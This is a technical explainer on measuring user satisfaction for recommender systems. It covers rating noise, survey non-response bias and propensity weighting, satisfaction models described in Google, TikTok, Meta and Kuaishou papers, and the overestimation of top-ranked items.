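When people rate the same films twice on a five-star scale, their two answers differ by roughly 0.56 to 0.82 stars (the root-mean-square difference). Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, show what this does to a model. They treat each answer as the user's average opinion of the item plus a random error:

r = μ + ε

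A perfect model would predict μ and still be wrong by ε. Its root-mean-square error would be the square root of the average variance of ε, which researchers call the magic barrier. If a user is equally likely to give a video three, four or five stars depending on her mood, the best prediction is four, with a root-mean-square error of √(2/3) ≈ 0.82 stars. The difference between two answers contains two such errors, so dividing the measured differences by √2 puts the barrier for those films at about 0.39 to 0.58 stars.

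Random errors of this kind do less harm in training than in testing. If errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 stars, the average of 100 answers is off by only about 0.05. But in testing, the errors make good models hard to tell apart. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) compares three recommenders against ratings that the same users gave the same items in several rounds. The ranking of the three could change between rounds, even though one was constructed to be as accurate as any model could be.

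To detect inconsistency directly, a platform has to ask users to rate the same item twice. Said and Bellogín used a 2011 survey in which 306 users of the film site Moviepilot rated films they had rated before, giving 6,299 repeat ratings across 2,329 films. Only the first ratings affected users' recommendations, so some of the disagreement between the two sets may come from that difference. Real changes of taste between the first and second rating also look like inconsistency.

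Because asking users to rate items twice takes a lot of effort, Said and Bellogín looked for a sign of inconsistency in ordinary ratings. They measured how much each user's ratings vary within a genre. A user who gives two comedies three stars each is more coherent than one who gives one comedy two stars and another five. Users with more coherent ratings also gave more similar ratings when asked again, with a rank correlation of about 0.4. The error in predicting ratings was 11.8 on a 100-point scale for the most coherent tenth of users, compared with about 28.6 for users overall.

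The lower prediction error for coherent users is partly close to automatic, because someone whose ratings barely vary is easy to predict whatever the reason. A user who gives everything four stars is perfectly coherent, but those ratings give the platform almost no information. Someone who loves some comedies and hates others would be rated less coherent and may simply be discerning. Dropping incoherent users would therefore improve the error figures but could make recommendations worse for people with complicated tastes. *Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems* makes the related objection that research in this area mostly tries to improve accuracy on stored data and rarely checks whether users have a better experience.

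Music services can collect repeated feedback without surveying users. Deezer's *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) uses whether a user plays a song or skips it, usually within 30 seconds. People return to songs far more than to films or books, so the service can see how consistently a user responds to the same song.

### Habits of answering, and answers meant to look good

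Errors caused by differences in how people use a rating scale do not average out. If Ana's ratings average 4.6 and Ben's average 3.1, a four is faint praise from Ana but high praise from Ben. People in some countries are also much more likely to choose the ends of a scale. Ana's generosity does little harm when a model ranks her own feed, because it raises all her predicted answers equally. The harm comes when the model compares items with different audiences. If two videos are equally good, but one has viewers who typically answer 4.5 and the other has viewers who typically answer 3.8, a model that doesn't account for who answered will treat the 0.7 difference as a difference in quality.

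People use rating scales differently, so a four from someone whose ratings average 4.6 may not mean the same as a four from someone whose ratings average 3.1. Subtracting each person's average corrects for this, turning the two fours into −0.6 and +0.9. But if the second person's average is low because the system serves them badly, the correction removes the dissatisfaction the survey is meant to measure. A better way to detect differences in scale use is to have everyone rate the same few described cases, such as a video that takes twenty minutes to answer a simple question. Differences in those ratings come mostly from how people use the scale, provided they understand the cases the same way.

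Some people tend to agree with any survey statement. A platform can detect this by reversing the statement for a random half of users. If 70% of one half agree that a video was worth their time and 40% of the other half agree that it was a waste of time, the figures add up to more than 100%, so at least some people are agreeing out of habit. A model trained only on the "worth their time" version would overestimate satisfaction, especially for videos whose viewers are most prone to this habit.

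People also choose answers that make them look good. Cena and colleagues cite evidence that some choose the midpoint to avoid seeming negative, and a viewer may praise a documentary because she thinks she ought to like it. Survey researchers have long dealt with this by asking indirectly, about how other people would feel. Asking one random group the direct question and another the indirect one shows how far the answers differ. Part of that difference may reflect people's true feelings, though, since a post that would anger most people may not anger the person answering.

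When people give survey answers that make them look good, collecting more answers does not help, because a model trained on those answers just gets better at predicting what people like to be seen approving of.

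## Correcting for who answers the survey

A platform can choose at random which users to survey, but only some of them will respond. Users who enjoyed a video may be more likely to respond than users who didn't. Response-rate bias is the error that arises when a user's chance of responding is related to the answer they would give.

This is a form of selection bias, so a platform can try to correct it with inverse propensity weighting. Weighting works if recorded facts about users explain why satisfied people answer more often, but it may change nothing if satisfaction itself makes people answer.

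### Google's weighted model

*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) describes a large commercial recommender at Google that surveyed users uniformly about items they had recently consumed. Users answered roughly 2% of the surveys. A satisfaction model trained on those answers predicted the answer for every other user and item. The recommender used these predictions, along with predictions of engagement, to rank items, so a bias in who answered could affect what everyone saw.

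The team found that the response rate rose with the survey score. Their chart covers response rates from about 1% to 3.5% and scores from about 3.75 to 4.75. But someone who ignores a survey leaves no score, and the team doesn't explain how they assigned scores to unanswered surveys. If they compared groups of users or items, the chart shows that groups with higher response rates also have higher scores. It doesn't show whether satisfied people answer more often than dissatisfied people in the same group, and the success of the correction depends on whether they do.

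The paper presents the problem as a causal graph:

```
                   Z (hidden causes)
                  /                 \
                 v                   v
survey --> decides to answer --> survey answer
shown
```

Z stands for whatever affects both the decision to answer and the answer, such as how much the user likes this sort of item. Ideally, the team would set "decides to answer" to yes for everyone, which would delete the arrows into it. Google can't force people to answer, so the team weights the answers it has. Strictly, Z is the confounder, though the paper uses that term for the response rate. The decision to answer determines which cases enter the data.

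An ordinary satisfaction model minimises its total error over the answered surveys. The new one minimises a weighted total:

loss = Σ over answered surveys of (prediction error) / P(answers | user, item, context)

In an invented example, a platform sends 50,000 surveys to each of two groups of users. Within each group, people who answer are exactly as satisfied as people who don't.

| | Response rate | Answers | Satisfied answers | Weight per answer |
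|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3% | 1,500 | 1,050 (70%) | 33.3 |
| Group B | 1% | 500 | 200 (40%) | 100 |

Of the 2,000 people who answered, 1,250 are satisfied, so the raw result is 62.5%. Weighting makes each group count as 50,000 people again and gives (1,050 × 33.3 + 200 × 100) / 100,000 = 55%, the true figure.

To estimate the chance of an answer, Christakopoulou and colleagues gave their neural network two outputs, or "heads". One head predicts the score and learns from the answered surveys. The other predicts whether the user will answer and learns from all the surveys shown. Its predictions supply the weights for the first head. Both heads train together and use the same numerical descriptions of users, items and contexts.

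Only 2% of surveys were answered, which made the response head hard to train. The team therefore discarded unanswered surveys at random until answered and unanswered ones were equally common. The head then learned faster and distinguished the two better. This also made its predictions far too high, so the team calibrated them to match the original data.

Calibration matters because balancing distorts the ratios between propensities as well as their size. In the example, the platform would keep 2,000 of the 98,000 unanswered surveys. Group A would then have 1,500 answers against about 990 non-answers, and group B 500 against about 1,010, for apparent response rates of 60% and 33%. Group B's answers would get only 1.8 times the weight of group A's instead of three times, and the weighted result would be 58.7%. If q is the prediction on the balanced data, the usual conversion is

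p = q / (q + 49(1 − q))

where 49 is the number of unanswered surveys in the original data for each one kept. This brings the two rates back to 3% and 1%.

### Large weights and clipping

Unequal weights add noise to the estimate. A common rule of thumb puts the effective number of answers at (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each answer. By this rule, the 2,000 answers in the example give about as much precision as 1,500 equally weighted ones. The loss is much greater when some people almost never answer.

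Christakopoulou and colleagues limited this by clipping the weights. The largest weight allowed was the inverse of the 25th percentile of the predicted response rates, and the smallest was the inverse of the 75th. These limits are tight, since they can change the weights of up to half of all cases. They acknowledge that the estimate is no longer fully unbiased after clipping.

Suppose a platform sends 20,000 surveys to each of five groups. Their response rates are 0.2%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%, and their true shares of satisfied users are 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, respectively. The lower and upper quartiles of the response rates are 1% and 3%, so clipping cuts the weight of the least responsive group from 500 to 100, a fifth of what it should be.

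| Method | Estimated satisfaction | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 59.2% | 2,040 |
| Clipped weights | 54.6% | about 1,660 |
| Full weights | 48.0% (the truth) | about 710 |

Clipping does more harm than good here, because it reduces the standard error from about 1.9 percentage points to 1.2 but adds a bias of 6.6 points. With a hundredth as many surveys, the standard error would be 19 points without clipping and 12 with it, so clipping would make more sense. A satisfaction model is closer to the second case, because it makes separate predictions for many kinds of users and items and has few survey answers for each.

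*Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025), which uses weighting elsewhere in recommendation, describes choosing appropriate propensities as a major unsolved challenge. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) smooths each estimated propensity towards a value for the whole collection, which reduces extreme weights without capping them. Its proof that smoothing can reduce bias assumes the best possible amount of smoothing. The method chooses the collection-wide value by minimising an upper bound on the bias, because minimising the bias directly is too hard.

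### Google's tests

In an offline test, Christakopoulou and colleagues sorted surveys by the predicted chance of an answer and compared the weighted model's errors with those of an unweighted one. The weighted model predicted scores better where answers were unlikely and no worse where they were likely. However, the researchers could calculate errors only for people who had answered. Giving more weight to respondents who were unlikely to answer tends to make a model fit them better, whether or not they resemble the people who didn't answer.

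In a live experiment, the team hashed users' cookies into random buckets and grouped the buckets into six bands by response rate. Rates were below 0.84% in the lowest band and 2.6% to 4.8% in the highest. Ranking with the weighted model reduced "unsatisfying engagement" in almost every band, with the largest reduction at the low end, but it rose slightly in the highest band. The team describes the overall reduction as significant but gives neither its size nor a definition of the metric.

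A slight loss among the most responsive users would be expected, since the model gives their answers less weight, and the gains elsewhere were larger. The bands are hard to interpret, though, because large random buckets would all have nearly the same response rate. The spread from 0 to 4.8% suggests that the buckets were small and that chance explains some of the differences between them.

The experiment is good evidence that the new model improved the metric, but weaker evidence that the model removed response-rate bias, because a partial correction could also have improved the metric.

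### When satisfaction decides who answers

Suppose instead that half of the users in every group are satisfied, and that satisfied users answer 3% of surveys while dissatisfied users answer 1%. Out of 100,000 surveys, the platform gets 1,500 satisfied answers and 500 dissatisfied ones, so the raw result is 75%. Every group has a response rate of 2%, so every answer gets a weight of 50 and the weighted result is still 75%. The data are missing not at random, which survey statisticians call non-ignorable non-response.

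Christakopoulou and colleagues write that their estimate becomes unbiased when the propensities are accurate. In this example, the propensities are accurate as their formula defines them, because the chance of an answer given the recorded user, item and context is exactly 2%, but the estimate is still 25 points too high. Their claim holds only if the recorded features account for everything that affects both the decision to answer and the answer, and their own graph includes a hidden cause, Z, that affects both. Features such as a user's favourite topics probably capture part of Z, and weighting removes that part of the bias. The answers alone are not enough to determine how much bias remains.

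Common checks on the weights also fail to detect this problem. *Why We Read Wikipedia* (2017) weighted a survey of the site's readers and tested whether the weighted respondents matched the whole readership on recorded features. The averages for the two groups never differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. This is a sensible test of the weights, but the respondents in the last example would pass it, because they match all users on everything except satisfaction.

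Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, explains how serious such errors can be with an equation by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng:

error = (correlation between answering and the outcome) × √((N − n)/n) × (standard deviation of the outcome)

Here N is the number of people the survey is meant to represent and n is the number who answer. In the example, the square root is √49 = 7 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so a correlation of only 0.07 produces the error of 25 points. A random sample of four people would typically be about as accurate as these 2,000 answers. Sending ten times as many surveys would not reduce the error, because N and n would grow by the same factor.

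Without assumptions about the users who didn't respond, we can infer almost nothing about overall satisfaction from the data. The true share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 1.5%, if none of those 98,000 users were satisfied, to 99.5%, if everyone was satisfied except the 500 who reported being dissatisfied.

A recommender needs to rank items correctly, which is easier than measuring satisfaction. If satisfied users were three times as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones for every item, the survey would overstate each item's odds of satisfaction by a factor of three but leave the order unchanged. The bias would still compress differences near the top of the scale. Items with true satisfaction rates of 50% and 80% would appear to have rates of 75% and 92%, so satisfaction would separate them less in a formula that also counts clicks.

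A survey can rank items in the wrong order when the link between satisfaction and answering differs between items. Suppose 60% of a tutorial's viewers are satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied viewers are equally likely to answer. Only 45% of a comedy clip's viewers are satisfied, but they are three times as likely to answer as its dissatisfied viewers. The survey will show 60% satisfaction for the tutorial and 71% for the clip.

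### TikTok's survey-submit model

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe a similar correction at TikTok. One TikTok survey asks whether the user liked a video, and another asks whether the video is appropriate for the platform and, if not, why. A "survey-submit model" predicts the chance that a user who sees a survey will submit an answer. One of its most important inputs is how many surveys the user has submitted before.

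They start from this formula:

P(like | shown) = P(like | answered) × P(answered | shown)

The right-hand side is actually the chance that a user answers and reports liking the video. In the earlier example of groups A and B, this is 0.70 × 3% = 2.1% for group A and 0.40 × 1% = 0.4% for group B, which hugely exaggerates the difference between them. The chance that a user likes the video has a second part:

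P(like | did not answer) × P(did not answer | shown)

A survey with a 2% response rate does not measure how satisfied the other 98% of users are. Yu and colleagues weight each answer by 1/P(answered | shown), as the Google team did. This fills in the missing answers by assuming that people who don't respond feel the same as similar people who do.

The figures show how far the average prediction was from the actual rate among people who answered. An error of −46% means the average prediction was 46% below the actual rate. They cover the two quarters of cases with the lowest predicted chance of an answer.

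| Predicted answer | Chance of answering | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not like the video | Lowest quarter | −7% | −2% |
| Did not like the video | Second quarter | +16% | +1% |
| Sexual content | Lowest quarter | −74% | −46% |
| Sexual content | Second quarter | −63% | +25% |
| Inappropriate | Lowest quarter | +57% | −30% |
| Inappropriate | Second quarter | −4% | −2% |

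All six errors shrank, but two changed sign and three are still 25% or more. Complaints about sexual content are probably rare among people who seldom answer, so these figures may be noisy, and the paper gives no margins of error. It also leaves out the half of cases most likely to produce an answer, so readers can't check whether the predictions got worse there, as the ranking did in Google's highest band.

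The correction also seems to overlap with other improvements. By itself, it raised the model's AUC by 0.012 to 0.028, depending on the question. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. After the team improved the rest of the network, adding the correction raised AUC by only 0.0002 to 0.002.

In live tests, the correction reduced the share of answers reporting sexual content by 1.44% and the share reporting inappropriate content by 3.53%. When Yu and colleagues weighted each answer by the inverse of its estimated chance of being submitted, the sexual-content share fell by 3.9%, and they take this larger fall as validation of the method. But the same survey-submit model supplied the weights for training and for this metric, so the metric cannot be used to detect errors in that model. Both the weighted and unweighted results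 would also be misleading if the new ranking changed who answered.

Evidence from outside the survey is more convincing. After TikTok launched the whole survey model, users reported 1.75% fewer videos and disliked 2.57% fewer. The correction was only one part of that model, so it may account for only some of these reductions.

Not every platform weights its survey answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He et al., 2026) describes a system that shows a survey with about 0.5% of video views. Users click on fewer than 2% of these surveys, so less than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. The paper mentions weighting as a way to correct response bias, but the system's training gives every comparison between answers equal weight. The survey appears only after a user has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the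 video. This ensures that people have seen enough to judge, but the platform never asks users who swipe away at once, and no weighting can recover their opinions.

### Asking again

A platform that suspects non-ignorable non-response needs new information about the people who did not answer. One way to get it is to contact them again. Suppose the platform surveys 1,000 people, half of them satisfied. At each attempt, 60% of the satisfied people who have not yet answered respond, compared with 20% of the dissatisfied people who have not yet answered.

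| | Satisfied answers | Dissatisfied answers | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Second attempt | 120 | 80 | 60% |

The platform sees only these answers, but it can work out how many people of each kind there are if it assumes that each kind is equally willing to answer both times. Satisfied answers fell to 40% of their earlier number, so 60% of satisfied people must have answered the first time, which gives 300/0.6 = 500 satisfied people. Dissatisfied answers fell to 80%, so 20% of dissatisfied people must have answered the first time, which gives 100/0.2 = 500 dissatisfied people. This recovers the true satisfied share of 50%.

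Li, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data*, make a weaker assumption. People's overall willingness to answer may change between the first two attempts, but among people with the same recorded characteristics, the odds ratio linking the outcome to answering must stay the same. They tested the method on a postal survey about voting in the 2020 American presidential election. Of 3,892 people, 1,312 answered the first invitation, 495 answered after another and 2,085 never answered.

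Voting has an official total against which to check the result, as satisfaction does not:

| Method | Estimated turnout |
|---|---|
| Respondents only | 86.2% |
| Weighting by recorded characteristics | 80.6% |
| Assuming non-responders resemble the last people to answer | 84.2% |
| Li, Ying and colleagues' weighted method | 66.5% |
| Official figure | 66.4% |

Ordinary weighting removed little more than a quarter of the error. Treating late respondents as if they were non-responders removed even less, because the two groups differed so much. Reported turnout was 87.9% among people who answered the first invitation and 81.9% among those who answered later, but the official figure implies only 42.4% among those who never answered. The almost exact match in the table is partly luck, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 54.8% to 78.1% and another version of the method gave 61.1%. The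 estimate is still much better than any of the conventional ones.

The method would be hard to use at a platform's usual response rates, because it relies on the first attempt removing a noticeable share of willing people from the pool. In the election survey, about a third of people answered the first time. If satisfied users answer 3% of surveys and dissatisfied users 1%, the first attempt removes hardly anyone. A second attempt at the same rates would then find 74.6% of respondents satisfied, compared with 75.0% the first time. With 100,000 surveys, chance could easily produce a larger difference.

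Bailey describes a more direct approach by Coppock and colleagues, in which researchers choose a random sample of non-responders and make every effort to get answers from them. Suppose the platform picks 1,000 of its 98,000 silent users and persuades 800 to answer, of whom 400 are satisfied. The other 200 could all be dissatisfied or all be satisfied, so between 40% and 60% of the 1,000 are satisfied. Apart from sampling error, overall satisfaction must then lie between 41% and 60%, compared with between 1.5% and 99.5% without the follow-up.

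An 80% response rate is hard to reach. Bailey notes that even academic surveys that run for months struggle to get 40%. If only 400 of the 1,000 people answered and half of those were satisfied, the share of all 1,000 who were satisfied could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. People may also have forgotten the video by the time the platform reaches them, or give kinder answers because it has paid them.

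### Randomised incentives

A platform can also experiment on the survey itself, by offering a random half of users a reward for answering or showing them a more prominent survey. Because the split is random, both halves are equally satisfied on average. If their answers differ, and the change to the survey did not affect anyone's opinion, the difference must come from who answered. Statisticians call such a change an instrument.

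A selection model uses this difference to correct the estimate. According to *Relaxing monotonicity in endogenous selection models and application to surveys* (2020), the classic version by the economist James Heckman has one equation for the outcome and another for whether it is observed. The instrument appears only in the second equation.

Bailey tried this approach on a 2019 survey of 3,573 Americans. Half were asked about politics, as in a conventional survey, and 61% of them answered. The other half could choose between politics, sports, films and health, and only 22% answered the political questions. Among all respondents, 77% were "absolutely certain" to vote in the next election. Conventional weighting lowered this to 75%, while the models that used the randomised choice gave about 57%, closer to normal turnout in midterm elections.

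These models assume that the offer does not interact with the outcome. But a free month's subscription, for instance, may attract mainly people who already like the service. Their answers would then distort the model's estimates, and Bailey warns that the result could be worse than with ordinary weighting. A reward may also make some people less willing to answer, which would violate another common assumption, that an instrument pushes everyone in the same direction.

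Low response rates also make this correction harder. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), a survey of professors, about 1.9% answered with no incentive or reminder, compared with 4.5% with the strongest combination of both. Suppose that a more prominent survey doubles everyone's odds of answering, raising the response rate from 3% to 5.8% among satisfied users and from 1% to 2% among dissatisfied users. The share of respondents who are satisfied falls only from 75.0% to 74.6%. The correction also depends on the curve the analyst assumes. With a probit curve, another standard choice, an equal rise in the response rate would lower the share to 72.7%. A very strong incentive would be more informative. If it raised the two groups' response rates to 57% and 30%, the share would fall to about 65%.

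*Selection in Surveys*, by Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, tested methods for correcting non-response bias on a labour market survey, checking the results against administrative records for the whole population. Participants differed greatly from non-participants, even after correction for observable characteristics. Randomising the incentives to take part made it possible to detect this bias, but existing methods for removing it gave wide ranges or estimates far from the true values.

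One reason was that incentives and reminder emails changed the mix of participants in opposite directions. Many methods place everyone on a single scale from willing to reluctant, but people fail to answer for different reasons. One user may not notice a survey, and another may see it and decide it isn't worth her time. Dutz and colleagues allowed for two kinds of unobserved difference between people, which brought their estimates closer to the records. A platform should therefore not assume that users who respond to a reminder resemble those who would respond to a payment.

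### Testing how much the bias could matter

If a platform cannot measure the link between satisfaction and answering, it can calculate how much the result would change under different assumptions. Let r be how many times as likely satisfied users are to answer as dissatisfied ones. Then

true odds of satisfaction = odds among answers / r

For a survey in which 75% of answers are satisfied, the odds are 3 to 1:

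| r | True share satisfied |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 67% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 38% |

This sensitivity analysis replaces the claim that weighting has removed the bias with a statement that others can dispute, for example that r is probably between 1 and 2, which puts satisfaction between 60% and 75%. A small study with intensive follow-up can help narrow the range.

The platform should not assume that r is the same for every question. Lafférs (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, used people's ratings of an interview as a proxy for their willingness to take part in an American election survey. Correcting for this willingness changed the life satisfaction results much more than the results for another question in the same survey. So a value of r estimated for "Did you like this video?" may be wrong for "Was it worth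 your time?"

The same calculation can test a ranking. Suppose 75% of survey answers for one video and 65% for another report satisfaction, and that satisfied and dissatisfied viewers of the second are equally likely to answer. The first video has a larger share of satisfied viewers only if its satisfied viewers are less than about 1.6 times as likely to answer as its dissatisfied ones.

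## Predicting satisfaction for items nobody rated

A platform's survey answers cover only a tiny share of what it has to rank, even if it weights them perfectly. An app with 100 million daily visitors and 1,700 candidate videos for each of them would need 170 billion predictions a day. If it collected 5,000 survey answers a day, it would have one answer for every 34 million predictions. A satisfaction model has to predict all the missing answers from facts about the user and the item.

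### How a satisfaction model works

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe such a model in unusual detail. They built it at Meta for a feed of recommended videos, using a survey that asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. The survey could appear after any video, even one the user had skipped.

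The model's inputs include the main system's predictions of likes and other actions, the user's recent rate of engagement, facts about the content, and signs of dislike. The label is the survey answer, with "likely" and "very likely" counted as 1 and "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as 0. The team dropped neutral answers because including them made the model worse at telling the two groups apart.

The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results up and converts the total to a probability p. Training looks for the weights that minimise

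loss = average of [−log p for a positive answer, −log(1 − p) for a negative one] + λ × (sum of squared weights)

A prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the answer is positive and 2.30 if it is negative, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. The last term penalises large weights, which stops the model from fitting quirks in a small set of answers. The team weighted its survey data to correct for who responded, but the training loss given in the paper counts every answer equally.

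Dropping neutral answers changes what a prediction means. A prediction of 0.76 then means a 76% chance of a positive answer among people who have a clear opinion. If a quarter of a video's viewers would answer neutrally, the prediction implies that only 57% of all its viewers would answer positively.

A model is calibrated if, among the cases where it predicts 70%, about 70% of answers are positive. Calibration matters because most platforms add predicted satisfaction to other predictions, as Christakopoulou and colleagues did at Google with their response-weighted model, and an inflated prediction would count for too much in the total. To check calibration, a platform sets some answers aside, groups them by predicted value and compares the predictions with the answers in each group.

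The check should also cover separate groups of users and items. If a model predicts 60% satisfaction for everyone, but the true figure is 45% for the quarter of users who are new and 65% for the rest, it is calibrated overall but wrong for both groups. Small groups are hard to check because 100 answers give a standard error of about five percentage points.

Such a model is most likely to fail for new users, because it has little data on them. Bakhshi and colleagues also trained a model to predict from behaviour and content whether users would return the next day. Its AUC (0.5 is no better than chance) was 0.83 for all users but only 0.63 for those with little recorded engagement.

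### Training survey answers alongside watch time

A platform can train its main ranking model on survey answers instead of building a separate model. But watch time and clicks supply thousands of training examples for every survey answer, so they determine nearly everything the model learns. Li and colleagues addressed this at Kuaishou by reserving a small set of parameters for the survey answers.

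They used a technique called low-rank adaptation, which leaves a large matrix of weights alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, thin matrices with a width of eight need 16,000 new numbers instead of a million, which is few enough to learn from sparse data. Watch time and clicks cannot alter these numbers. A small network on top of them learns a satisfaction score s from pairs of videos, one with a better answer than the other:

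loss = −log σ(s of the better video − s of the worse video)

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A further loss pushes the main ranking towards the order in the survey answers. Because the first loss depends only on differences, s shows which of two videos is likely to be more satisfying, but not how likely either is to satisfy a user.

In one of two offline tests, the method scored 0.373 on a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect. SAQRec, an earlier satisfaction model that fills in missing answers, scored 0.358, and a ranker that received the answers as extra training data scored 0.335. Li and colleagues rebuilt both of these models on their own system for the comparison.

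The paper also reports a seven-day live test in two parts of the app. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, dissatisfied ones fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and watch time rose by about half a percent in both. It calls the improvements statistically significant but gives no margins of error.

### Meta's interest model for Facebook Reels

In January 2026 Meta described its User True Interest Survey model, which predicts whether a short video on Facebook Reels matches the viewer's interests. Lv and colleagues at Meta had presented the work at a conference in 2025. Meta asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and they answer from 1 to 5. It receives thousands of answers a day and weights them to correct for sampling and non-response. It then converts each answer to one of two values, partly to remove noise.

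Meta's main ranking model predicts many kinds of engagement for each user and video. The interest model is a small layer on top that takes these predictions as inputs, along with new features describing the user's behaviour, the content and signs of interest. It outputs the probability that the video matches the user's interests. A few thousand answers a day are enough to train this small layer to combine existing predictions, though too few to train a large network from scratch.

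Meta uses this probability at both ends of the ranking pipeline. In the last stage, it is one input to the scoring formula, where a high value modestly boosts a video and a low one demotes it. The formula can only boost videos that retrieval has already selected. In retrieval, Meta uses the probability to revise each user's interest profile and to look for more candidates that fit the revised profile. It also trains some of its retrieval models to imitate the interest model's predictions.

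Offline, Meta compared the model with the rule it had used before to guess people's interests:

| Measure | Definition | Old rule | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged videos that match | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | Share of matching videos that get flagged | 45.4% | 66.1% |

The news site Social Media Today reported that Meta's alignment with true interests had risen from 48.3% to more than 70%, but this compares the old rule's precision with the new model's accuracy. Precision rose from 48.3% to 63.2%, so more than a third of the videos the model flags as matching users' interests do not match them.

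The three measures together also reveal how common matches were. Both columns are consistent with about 39% of the videos matching, which gives these approximate counts for every 1,000 videos:

| | Old rule | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and a match | 178 | 260 |
| Flagged, but not a match | 191 | 151 |
| Match, but not flagged | 215 | 133 |
| Neither | 416 | 456 |

Flagging videos at random would have given a precision of 39%, so the old rule was only slightly better than chance. Its accuracy was a little lower than the 61% Meta would have got by flagging nothing. The new model is a large improvement on a weak starting point. The ranking formula uses the model's probability instead of a yes-or-no flag, so the model can still be useful when many of its flags are wrong, provided it usually gives matching videos higher probabilities.

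In live tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2% and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta doesn't report margins of error or how long the tests ran. If the ratings came from the same survey question the model had learned to predict, the improvement shows that the model works as designed, but not that the question was the right one to ask. Meta names several remaining problems, including users with little engagement history and bias in how it samples and delivers the surveys.

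### What engagement inputs cannot reveal

A model can treat two videos differently only if its inputs for them differ. Suppose a user is as likely to watch, like and share a clip of strangers arguing as a woodworking clip. In surveys, 80% of people like her say the woodworking clip matches their interests, and 40% say the same of the argument. A layer whose only inputs are the engagement predictions has to give both clips the same probability of matching her interests, about 60% if they are equally common in the data. More survey answers would make that estimate more precise, but the layer would still give both clips the same probability.

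The layer can learn which kinds of engagement go with satisfaction. If people who share a video are usually satisfied and people who comment on it often aren't, the layer will give shares more weight than comments. It can also undo some known distortions. For example, predicted watch time is higher for long videos, but a layer that also receives the video's length can learn to correct for this.

Bakhshi and colleagues measured how much each engagement signal reveals about the answer to their survey question, and found that the mutual information was below 0.15 for every signal. They present this as a strength of the survey, because it adds information that engagement misses, but it also means the answers may be hard to predict from engagement. If the figure is in bits, someone using a signal at that limit could guess an evenly split yes-or-no answer correctly at most 72% of the time. Several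 signals together can reveal more than any one of them, but no way of combining them can add information that they lack.

The model needs other kinds of input to get past this limit. Content features could separate woodworking from arguments, and a user's earlier survey answers could show that she dislikes arguments she can't stop watching. Both Meta models include content features. A platform can measure how much they help by training the model with and without them and comparing the errors on videos with similar engagement predictions but different survey answers.

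### Why the top-ranked items disappoint

The selection effect that contributes to Goodhart's law also affects predicted satisfaction, so even a model that is right on average will overestimate the items it ranks highest. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) gives an example from advertising. Two adverts both have a true click rate of 0.5, and a model independently predicts either 0.6 or 0.4 for each, with equal probability. The system picks the advert with the higher prediction. At least one advert gets 0.6 in three cases out of four, so the average prediction for the winner is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55, even though the predictions for each advert are unbiased.

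The effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose 100 videos each have a true satisfaction rate of 0.70, and their predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The largest of the 100 errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the top video's predicted rate averages about 0.95. The user is still only 70% likely to be satisfied with it. With ten candidates, the top prediction would average about 0.85.

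In practice, prediction errors are rarely independent. If a model overrates a genre, it overrates many of that genre's videos together, and they can fill the top of the feed. Candidates also differ from the training data, which include only items that an earlier ranker chose to show. Fan and colleagues point out that this makes the overestimation worse, because the model is least reliable for items unlike those it was trained on. On a large real advertising dataset, they found that uncorrected predictions for the selected adverts were consistently off by more than 3%.

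Their remedy is a form of shrinkage, which moves each prediction towards the average:

corrected prediction = average + λ × (prediction − average)

λ = 1 − (variance due to error) / (total variance of the predictions)

In the example of 100 equally good videos, all the variance is error, so λ is 0 and every video gets the correct 0.70. If half the variance reflects real differences, λ is 0.5, and a prediction of 0.90 becomes 0.80. Fan and colleagues estimate the error by retraining the model on resampled data or from different random starting points and measuring how much its predictions change. This detects only errors that vary between versions. If every version lacks the information that separates woodworking from arguments, their predictions will all be wrong in the same way, and the method will miss the error.

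Using the same λ for every item leaves their order unchanged, though it does affect how much satisfaction counts in a formula that also includes clicks. The order can change if each prediction shrinks according to its own uncertainty. In this example, true satisfaction varies around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05:

| | Prediction | Standard error | After shrinkage | Prediction minus one standard error |
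|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established video | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| New video | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The last column shows an uncertainty penalty, a cruder method that subtracts a multiple of the standard error. Both methods put the established video first. If a platform always applied either one, new videos would not get the exposure needed to reduce the uncertainty about them, so it has to show some of them anyway.

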